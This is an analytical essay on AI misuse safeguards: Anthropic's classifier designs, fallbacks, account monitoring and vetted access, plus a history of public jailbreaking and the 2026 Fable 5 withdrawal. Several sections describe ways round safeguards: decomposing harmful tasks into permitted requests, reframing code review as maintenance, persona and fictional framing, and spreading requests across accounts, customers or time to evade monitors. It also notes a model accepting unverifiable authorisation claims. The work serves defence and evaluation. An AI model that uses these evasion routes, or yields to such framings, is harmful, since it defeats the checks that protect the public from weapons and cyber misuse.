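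They offset the added computation by checking in two stages. The first stage uses little computation, screens everything, and passes on only what looks suspicious. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, which takes almost no computation to run and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Probes and classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than two classifiers would.

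Training the probe raises a problem that resembles gradual escalation. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge every token, and a harmful exchange may have a perfectly innocent beginning. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to distrust innocent beginnings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/T}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/T}}$$

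where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens and $T$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. In a harmful exchange, the probe can treat the opening as harmless at almost no penalty, provided that it raises the alarm later. In a harmless exchange, any confident alarm carries a heavy penalty. Averaging also keeps one odd word from stopping an answer.

The paper compares four systems. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that obtained more than five of eight forbidden answers, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

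| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

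The newest design clearly uses less compute than the older one. If the older design still added the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest would add less than 1%.

The gain in security is less certain, because testers found few vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the older design, testers would still have found two or fewer about one time in four. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The corresponding chance for that system is about one in seven. The results are also hard to compare because the systems protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

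Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but their table suggests that the new design accounts for little of that fall. The older design, rebuilt with newer training and thresholds, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. They add in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had found none in that system, so their failure to find one in the final system is only moderate evidence that none exists.

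### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% can mean that nearly everyone a classifier blocks is innocent, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it will almost certainly catch the harmful one and will block about 100 of the others. In general, the number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one is

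$$\frac{(1-b)\,f}{b\,s}$$

where $b$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $f$ the rate of false positives and $s$ the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches. Raising $s$ from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the result. Halving $f$ halves it.

A single flag is therefore poor evidence against a user. In this example, only about 1% of flagged requests are harmful, so a company that banned people after one flag would mostly ban honest customers.

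The ratio improves if the classifier only judges requests on a dangerous subject, where harmful requests are more common. If one biology question in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would block about one harmless question for each harmful one. But the error rates would probably rise, because harmless biology questions are harder to tell from harmful ones.

OpenAI's filters work partly in this way. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast first classifier decides whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and a second, which uses more compute, examines the conversations that do. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak instead. Filtering by subject does not require inferring intentions, but an attacker may be able to disguise the subject too.

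In FAR.AI's tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI tested whole systems, so the results do not show how much of the difference comes from classifiers.

### The safety margin and the fallback in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a larger safety margin than any earlier model. As a hypothetical example, if a classifier scored requests from 0 to 100 and nearly everything harmful scored above 60, Anthropic could block requests from 60 upwards. But a disguise that lowered a harmful request's score from 70 to 55 would then get it through. With a limit of 40, the classifier would still block the disguised request, but it would also block every harmless request scoring between 40 and 60, adding false positives.

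To make this drawback more tolerable, Anthropic replaced most refusals with a fallback. When the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers it and the user receives a notice. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

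Falling back to a weaker model is safe only if that model lacks the dangerous ability or refuses to use it. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, concludes that Fable 5.1 offers attackers essentially the same ability as the weaker model, Opus 4.8, because the classifiers intervened throughout Anthropic's tests of cyber ability. This conclusion holds only as long as nobody gets past the classifiers.

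An attacker can also use the notice to learn which messages triggered the classifiers. Anthropic tests for this with an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the model, learns when the classifiers block it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

Before Fable 5's release, a bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak. However, Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

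According to the same announcement, fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to a weaker model. This figure can't be compared directly with a rate for single requests. If each session contained 20 messages and alarms were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of messages. Some users were also affected more than others, since Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology questions. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 also passed routine incident response and basic forensic work to the weaker model. At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier against one reported technique, which caused more false positives in everyday programming.

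Anthropic has since narrowed the blocks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. The company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now usually get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less than patients or students. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* relays complaints from the preceding weeks that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task.

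Fewer fallbacks do not prove that a classifier has become more accurate, because one that simply blocked less would also cause fewer fallbacks. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research. Outsiders would also need to know how many harmful requests each version missed, and how well the new one withstands deliberate attacks.

ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the company's claim that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Some of that reduction may come from a change in the rules. Anthropic lets all Fable 5.1 users search for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often need it. The safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, because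 Anthropic set a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

### Requests that each pass the classifier

None of these measures does much to stop decomposition, and the best evidence comes from Anthropic's own system card. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic to attack Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions the testers split the task into educational or defensive requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without telling the model the target or the overall purpose. The model blocked requests that stated the purpose.

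Six of the ten sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers got one with the help of a less capable model, which supplied the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, which would mean that Fable 5.1 added little. Testing that prediction would require giving the weaker model the same tasks, time and human guidance, but not Fable 5.1's answers.

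Another outside test shows that results depend heavily on the form of the attack. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker that conversed with Fable 5.1 to try to get answers to 200 harmful or dual-use questions. The attacker got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

Detecting a harmful task that has been split into parts requires a monitor that keeps a record of earlier requests. In 2025, Yueh-Han and co-authors proposed monitors that judge each new request in light of the earlier ones. Brown and colleagues, who used biology questions to test decomposition against GPT-5, designed their benchmark for defences that keep such a record across conversations. An exchange classifier does part of this job, but only within one conversation, and Trajectory Labs' testers used several conversations in one of their successful sessions.

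Monitoring accounts can also turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose the earlier classifier, with its 0.1% false positive rate, checks accounts that each send 1,000 requests a month. An honest account will collect about one false flag. Suppose also that one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker who sends ten openly harmful requests, which keeps the overall share of harmful requests at one in 100,000. If the company investigates accounts with eight or more flags, it will catch nearly all the attackers, and only about one honest account in 100,000 will get that many flags by chance. The company would investigate roughly 100 attackers for each honest user, whereas blocking single requests stopped 100 honest requests for each harmful one.

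In practice, false flags cluster on certain accounts, such as a toxicologist's, because the same work sets off the classifier every day. An attacker can divide ten requests among ten accounts and collect one flag on each. Someone who uses decomposition may collect no more flags than an honest user, since every part looks harmless. Counting flags therefore works best against people who repeatedly ask for forbidden things, including those who retry a jailbreak many times. To catch decomposition, a monitor has to compare the content of the requests.

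### What monitoring costs in privacy

A company can only compare requests that it has kept. Some business customers had contracts under which Anthropic stored none of their data, but from 9 June 2026 it made an exception for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts and answers from these models for 30 days. It gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, a pattern that can't be seen in any single request. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only across many requests.

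Anthropic staff cannot read this material by default. A small group of reviewers can open conversations in controlled cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the material after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep, and promises not to train models on the data. Customers still have to trust these arrangements. A patient attacker can also spread the parts of a task over more than 30 days.

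For banks, law firms and hospitals, the difficulty was often legal as well as a matter of trust, because rules restrict who may see their records. On 1 September, after customers raised concerns, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the new system, in which a customer can keep the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software examines a moving window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen login details. It sends any alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

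This arrangement suits a bank that worries about a stolen password or a dishonest employee. It is weaker if the customer itself is the attacker, because the attacker then receives the alarm. The announcement describes monitoring across one customer's sessions and accounts, but not across different customers, so an attacker who divided a task between two companies' accounts might go undetected.

Anthropic plans to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention, so for now Anthropic is giving up the stored record of their use that it says effective detection requires. It consulted more than 100 customers on the design, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautions that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part. Smaller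 firms and the people whose data the customers hold may weigh the drawbacks differently.

OpenAI has taken a similar course. According to The Stack, it introduced a comparable policy in August, shortly before Anthropic's announcement.

### Vetted access

Monitoring accounts also depends on the company being able to tell which accounts belong together. Sun and colleagues proved that requests alone are not enough to determine this. With vetted access, the company gets the missing information by checking who users are before giving them more permissive safeguards.

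Anthropic runs two such schemes. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to models, including Mythos 5.1, that block fewer biology requests. The Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work with Opus 5, and Anthropic intends to add Mythos 5.1 to it. False positives do the most damage among experts whose ordinary work looks dangerous, and both schemes reduce them for this group while letting Anthropic keep strict limits for everyone else.

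Asking users in the conversation about their work would be a poor substitute, because an attacker can claim any profession. In Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The operators of the GTG-1002 campaign made such claims when they presented themselves as security testers.

Vetting has its own drawbacks. A student, an independent researcher or a small firm may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than a university laboratory or a large company, so the people with the fewest alternatives may remain under the strictest safeguards. Verified accounts are also more valuable to thieves. Anthropic reports that some of the attempted misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring how an account is used.

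## How people came to publish jailbreaks, 2022 to 2026

People began posting ways around ChatGPT's safeguards soon after OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. The best known was DAN, a persona that supposedly had no rules, which spread on Reddit that winter. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced its spread in *Do Anything Now*. The earliest copy they found dates from 8 January 2023, in a Reddit forum for sharing useful prompts. About a month later, variants appeared in other Reddit forums and on Discord, a chat service where many communities are invitation-only.

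Phone owners used the word "jailbreak" long before people applied it to AI models. Inie, Stray and Derczynski mention in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) that early iPhone users jailbroke their phones to change the background picture or install pirated software. An attack on ChatGPT needed only ordinary language, not the specialised knowledge it took to get past a phone's controls, and most people who could read the reply could judge whether the attack had worked. Anyone could publish the result as a screenshot, and others could repeat the attack by copying the text.

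### The first publishers

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of these early publishers in December 2022 and January 2023, for an average of almost an hour each. They started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, students, software engineers, a professional security tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google. Nearly all were men, partly because only four of the twelve people the researchers approached who weren't men agreed to take part.

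The activity had no settled name yet. Six interviewees called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming. Interviewees also used at least 18 rarer terms, including alchemy and spellcasting. Inie and colleagues chose "red teaming", but they use it more loosely than security professionals usually do. Most of their interviewees were experimenting in their own time, without any arrangement with the developer.

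Curiosity and fun were the main motives. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one interviewee said. Many also worried about where the technology was heading, and one wanted to show the public that safeguards would fail against a clever opponent, despite what OpenAI's chief executive believed. Others mentioned attention or work. One had written a post that about 100,000 people saw, and another hoped to get a job doing this. Most interviewees estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on a single attack.

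The interviewees disagreed about how much harm a jailbreak could do. Several doubted that offensive text, which got most of the press coverage, was the most serious problem. One argued that a rude reply in a private chat harms nobody if only the person who asked for it sees it, but that an attack on a chatbot that posts on social media can hurt other people. Interviewees were more concerned about misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on software that relies on a language model.

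The active community was small, "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter" by one interviewee's estimate. They traded ideas in group chats and built on each other's attempts. They credited one another carefully, but most kept poor records, and much of what they knew was scattered across the internet in screenshots. A few people collected examples in blog posts and repositories, which the developers used. One professional red-teamer described giving up on academic methods and copying what Twitter users were doing. Publishing jailbreaks drew little disapproval at this stage, and only one interviewee remembered any criticism for it, on a single occasion.

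All 28 interviewees said they had no interest in doing harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to crimes in an interview. They had also looked for people who published openly, so their sample would have missed anyone with a reason to hide. Shen and colleagues point to research that had already found jailbreak prompts in underground services built to misuse public models. The interviews are good evidence of why people published jailbreaks in the first months, but they cannot establish what readers did with the jailbreaks.

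### Jailbreak Chat and the spread of copied prompts

Early in 2023, Alex Albert, then a student, set up Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreak prompts and let visitors vote on how well each one worked. Shen and colleagues found 79 prompts there, dated from February to May 2023, after which the site stopped updating. Inie and colleagues describe a study that sorted 78 of the site's prompts into ten patterns. Albert later joined Anthropic. According to Inie and colleagues, developers urgently needed people with this kind of experience, and hardly any formal red teams for language models existed at the time of their interviews.

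Jailbreak Chat was one of 14 sources that Shen and colleagues searched, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They collected 15,140 prompts, of which users of the platforms had identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Three websites supplied 509 of these, six Discord servers 469, and three Reddit forums 425. The other two jailbreaks came from existing datasets. The researchers chose sources known for sharing prompts, so the 1,405 are a large sample of the jailbreaks in circulation.

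At least 803 accounts had shared a jailbreak, 632 of them only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the people involved were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average, or about 250 in total. The most prolific account posted 36 over 250 days on three Discord servers, and it quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

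The researchers compared the prompts' wording and grouped copies and variants into 131 families. More than 90% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. These small families circulated for 42 days on average and came from about two accounts each, while the 11 larger ones lasted 208 days on average and involved about 24 accounts each. Some of the difference in duration arises because the researchers measured from a family's first posting to its last, and a family with few postings is less likely to span many months. The original DAN family lasted from January to October 2023.

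Shen and colleagues suggest that people passed on the prompts that worked. Their tests on GPT-3.5 only partly support this. Of 55 prompts from the large families, 15 succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 16 of 129 from the smaller ones. Popular prompts were more likely to be very effective, but about half of the very effective prompts in the tests had never become popular.

Some people also kept their prompts from becoming popular. One family of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the accompanying comments, users asked others not to repost the prompts in public, so that nobody would detect them.

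From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks each month, replacing Reddit and Discord as the main sources. Users of these sites had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer the two as a service, so visitors no longer had to copy the prompt. FlowGPT accounted for 405 of the 509 website prompts, so the change may reflect that site's growth more than a general change of habit.

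### How long a published prompt kept working

A prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working. Shen and colleagues tested separately whether prompts worked by putting 390 questions to three versions of GPT-3.5, asking each question several times. The questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered the question instead of refusing or evading it.

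| Version of GPT-3.5 | Direct question | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The first column is high because the policy restricted some subjects that the model discussed freely. For example, the model answered 97% of direct questions about political lobbying, so a jailbreak could add almost nothing there. The results for illegal activity give a better idea of what the prompts could do. The March version answered 5% of those questions when asked directly, 52% with an average jailbreak from the large families, and 100% with the best one.

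Published prompts worked about as well on the June version as on the March one. On average, adding a jailbreak to a question made the November version much less likely to answer than asking directly. It even refused to add one and one when the request included a familiar jailbreak. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The refused sum suggests that the safeguard was triggered by the prompt, regardless of the question. Small automatic changes to the wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%.

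OpenAI had made copying a prompt unchanged far less useful, but people who could alter one still had an advantage. The three prompts from small families that still worked more than 80% of the time also suggest this, because a safeguard built around well-known text would be most likely to miss obscure text. Two of the three came from Discord.

Researchers and companies had little formal exchange at the time. Shen and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI, three other model developers and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged the report.

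### Contests and arenas

Organisers started turning the hobby into a competition in 2023. HackAPrompt, which Sander Schulhoff and colleagues ran online that spring, attracted more than 2,800 people, who submitted over 600,000 prompts. Contestants had to make a model produce a set phrase at each of ten levels, with filters and instructions that became harder to get around. Inie and colleagues question whether this goal influenced the strategies people used. Because the phrase was harmless, the contest tested only whether a model would abandon its instructions. A model might do that easily and still refuse to help with a weapon. Contestants also submitted single prompts, so they could not escalate gradually over a conversation.

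In August 2023, DEF CON, an annual hackers' convention in Las Vegas, hosted a public red-teaming contest with support from the White House. The organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations with models from eight developers. The developers had agreed to take part, so this was red-teaming in the strict sense. Participants could talk to a model over several turns, but each session lasted only 50 minutes and people averaged about eight conversations each, so most attempts must have been short. The contest could show that many people could find some failure quickly, but it was less suited to finding failures that take hours of work.

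For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), researchers asked 92 people with different backgrounds to write jailbreaks. According to Inie and colleagues' summary, people without technical training could jailbreak the models, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often. Some participants had a language model help them write the prompts. The researchers then built an early prototype that generated jailbreaks automatically.

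Participants in later programmes spent much more time. Active participants in Anthropic's invited tests of its classifiers spent at least 16 hours each on average, whereas Inie's interviewees typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. In the public challenge of February 2025, participants sent almost 900 messages each on average, and very few teams passed every level. The targets differ too much for a direct comparison with HackAPrompt, but most people would not have got far against this system in an afternoon.

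By then, some contests had become permanent. Gray Swan, the security company that later tested Fable 5.1, runs an online arena with a series of challenges and cash prizes. In its contest on AI agents in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. Most of these attacks were prompt injections. An arena gives its sponsors a large supply of recent attacks and gives entrants permission, rules and possibly some money. The organiser also receives each attempt as the entrant makes it, so it sees new techniques before the public does, whereas in 2023 developers found out about techniques posted on Reddit at the same time as everybody else.

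### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known individual publisher goes by Pliny the Liberator and has not revealed his identity. When he and his collaborator John V appeared on a podcast, the producers disguised their voices, according to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI Pliny the Liberator*.

He is known for jailbreaking new models quickly. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 p.m., he posted a prompt on X that got past the model's safeguards, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. The prompt worked for anyone who pasted it into ChatGPT until OpenAI fixed the problem. He has also published a collection of prompts for models from several companies.

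Coinlive's *OpenAI Banned Then Unbanned AI Hacker Pliny* credits Pliny with founding a Discord server devoted to jailbreaking. The server has more than 20,000 members by one count. Latent Space gives 40,000 for what appears to be the same server and says John V co-founded it. Neither figure measures how many people create jailbreaks. In 2023, the Reddit forum dedicated to jailbreaking had about 13,500 members, but Shen and colleagues found jailbreak prompts from only 183 accounts there. Pliny also leads a group called BT6, whose 28 members describe themselves as white-hat hackers, who look for weaknesses without intending harm.

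Latent Space describes the group's aims as radical transparency and open-source AI security, and says the members refuse to "lobotomize" models in the name of safety. These aims can conflict, since someone who thinks safeguards damage a model has less reason to welcome a developer's fix for a published jailbreak than a researcher who wants safeguards to improve. Latent Space also reports that Pliny turned down a challenge from Anthropic, probably the classifier contest of February 2025.

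OpenAI restricted some of his customised versions of ChatGPT, including one designed to jailbreak GPT-4o. Coinlive reports that it later banned his account and then reinstated it. But he has also worked with the company, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has given him money. That money came from outside the companies whose models he attacks and was not tied to a particular result, as a bounty is, so it leaves him freer than a contractor to decide what to publish.

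Latent Space also claims that a distinctive piece of text from his prompts is now so deeply embedded in models that it has turned up unprompted in WhatsApp messages. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, so widely copied jailbreaks could plausibly end up in the training data, but a few strange messages would be weak evidence that this had happened. If it does happen, later models learn from the attacks on earlier ones, which is an unintended side effect of publication. That might make a model easier to manipulate, or help its developer teach it to recognise the attempt.

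### From copied text to professional work

For a while, copied text and skilled conversation both worked on leading models. Crescendo, which relies on conversation, became public a month before Pliny's GPT-4o prompt, which could be copied. Once a developer has seen a fixed text, it can train a model or filter to recognise it, as OpenAI appears to have done in 2023. Someone using Crescendo writes new messages each time and adapts them to the replies, so there is no single text to recognise. A published description of the method can therefore stay useful for longer than a fixed prompt, but readers have to do more themselves to use it.

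Automation overlapped with both. Inie and colleagues chose to study only manual attacks, although researchers had already used language models to attack other language models. Soon afterwards, two teams independently built automatic jailbreaking tools, and each named theirs AutoDAN, after the Reddit persona. Experts' programs may make jailbreaking easy for novices again, as it was in 2023, when people pasted prompts they could not have written.

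Whether jailbreaking a model takes a professional now depends heavily on the model. FAR.AI's cost estimates suggest that a hobbyist could afford to develop a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than most people would spend for fun. Specialists with privileged access can still find jailbreaks quickly. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.6 before release and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks, often within hours.

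Much of this work is now paid. Developers hire firms such as Trajectory Labs and offer rewards to outsiders. There are far more employers than in the winter of 2022–23, when one interviewee hoped that somebody would pay for this. Payment usually comes with conditions, such as limits on which systems a tester may attack and when they may discuss the results. Amateurs still post jailbreaks on social media without such conditions.

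In June 2026, Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a multi-agent attack, which Anthropic disputes, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Within days, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Pliny's post may not have been the cause, since Brown (2026), in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, cites reporting that the government had acted on an urgent warning from Amazon about a jailbreak. Even so, people who published jailbreaks could now see that reporting one might lead to the public losing access to a model.

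On 24 July, six weeks after the order, Pliny announced that he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it. The claim is unverified. A few screenshots could not show that the jailbreak works across a whole domain, so an independent evaluator would need the technique and a fixed set of harmful requests to test it on. The evaluator could do this privately and publish only the success rate. Until someone does, the announcement is much stronger evidence that Pliny changed what he publishes than that the models are vulnerable to a universal jailbreak.

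## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later, after the US government restricted who could use it. By then, Pliny and a group of Amazon researchers had each reported bypassing the model's safeguards. They used different methods, and Anthropic names only Amazon's report as the cause of the government's order, though much of the coverage merges the two.

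### From release to return

Pliny announced on 10 June that he had jailbroken the model. The next day, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass Amazon researchers had found. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had already notified Anthropic, and that Jassy raised the matter during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked the company for feedback.

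On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so. In three calls with officials, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the safeguards and argued that this bypass was much less dangerous than one that removed them altogether. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. As quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required a licence before any "foreign person", wherever located, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

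Talks in Washington stalled the following week, but on 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had produced "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

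### Pliny's claim and Amazon's report

Pliny claimed on X that he had carried out a multi-agent attack on Fable 5. According to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), he described combining disguised characters, fictional and academic framing, decomposition and a modified version of the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and said that decomposition had worked best. His evidence was his own screenshots, which nobody is known to have independently verified. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

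Pliny and Anthropic could both be right about what happened. Pliny could have assembled forbidden material without defeating any classifier if the attack succeeded mainly through decomposition. Screenshots also can't show how much Fable 5 contributed, because the modified Opus 4.8 may have supplied the harmful parts.

Anthropic privately showed the Amazon researchers' report to Katie Moussouris, who founded the company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She describes the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then manually turned its output into scripts for testing the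 repairs, in several steps. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic mentions a team of agents.

Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. This fits Moussouris's account, since a script that checks a repair may have to trigger the flaw first, and an attacker could use the same script.

### How narrow the Amazon bypass was

Anthropic tested whether less capable models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's tests. Several of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tried eight models on the one exploit demonstration, and all of them reproduced it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers had blocked as part of their safety margin.

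If these results are accurate, the demonstration gave attackers nothing new. The results are weaker evidence of how much of Fable 5's ability the technique can unlock. Many models can find easy flaws, so a test on easy flaws would give the same result whether the technique unlocked a little of that ability or nearly all of it. A better test would use code with flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses, and check whether the technique gets Fable 5 to find them too. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models, but its published account does not describe such a test.

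Such a test would also help settle a much more alarming claim. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, drawing on administration officials, reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The article gives no technical evidence for this and does not name the other five companies.

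Amazon's public statement neither supports nor contradicts either side. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion committed since 2023, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

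The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, could have provided a more independent view, but its assessment reached the public through Anthropic. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Safeguards can be strong overall and still have a serious gap. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. If so, outsiders have little chance of checking what it found.

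### What the fix changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only the technique as reported, so it does not indicate how well the classifier would block variations.

The fix produces more false positives during ordinary coding and debugging. It also sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the code flaws described in Amazon's report. For code that simple, the fix may therefore only change which model does the work. It adds protection on tasks where Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.8, but the published evidence does not establish how well Amazon's technique worked on those tasks.

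Moussouris had argued before the fix that nobody could remove this behaviour without making the model worse for defenders, who find, repair and test flaws every day. After Fable 5 returned, she complained about "trigger-happy guardrails". The extra false positives support her prediction that a fix would make the model worse for defenders, but Anthropic has not said how many there were, so it is hard to judge how much worse it became.

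### The government's case

The administration based part of its case on Anthropic's own description of its models. Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release because of its hacking abilities. If only the safeguards made Fable 5 fit for public release, a way around them was a reason to withdraw it. David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, wrote that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or remove the model. He also thought it inconsistent for a company known for AI safety to dismiss the jailbreak as not serious, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

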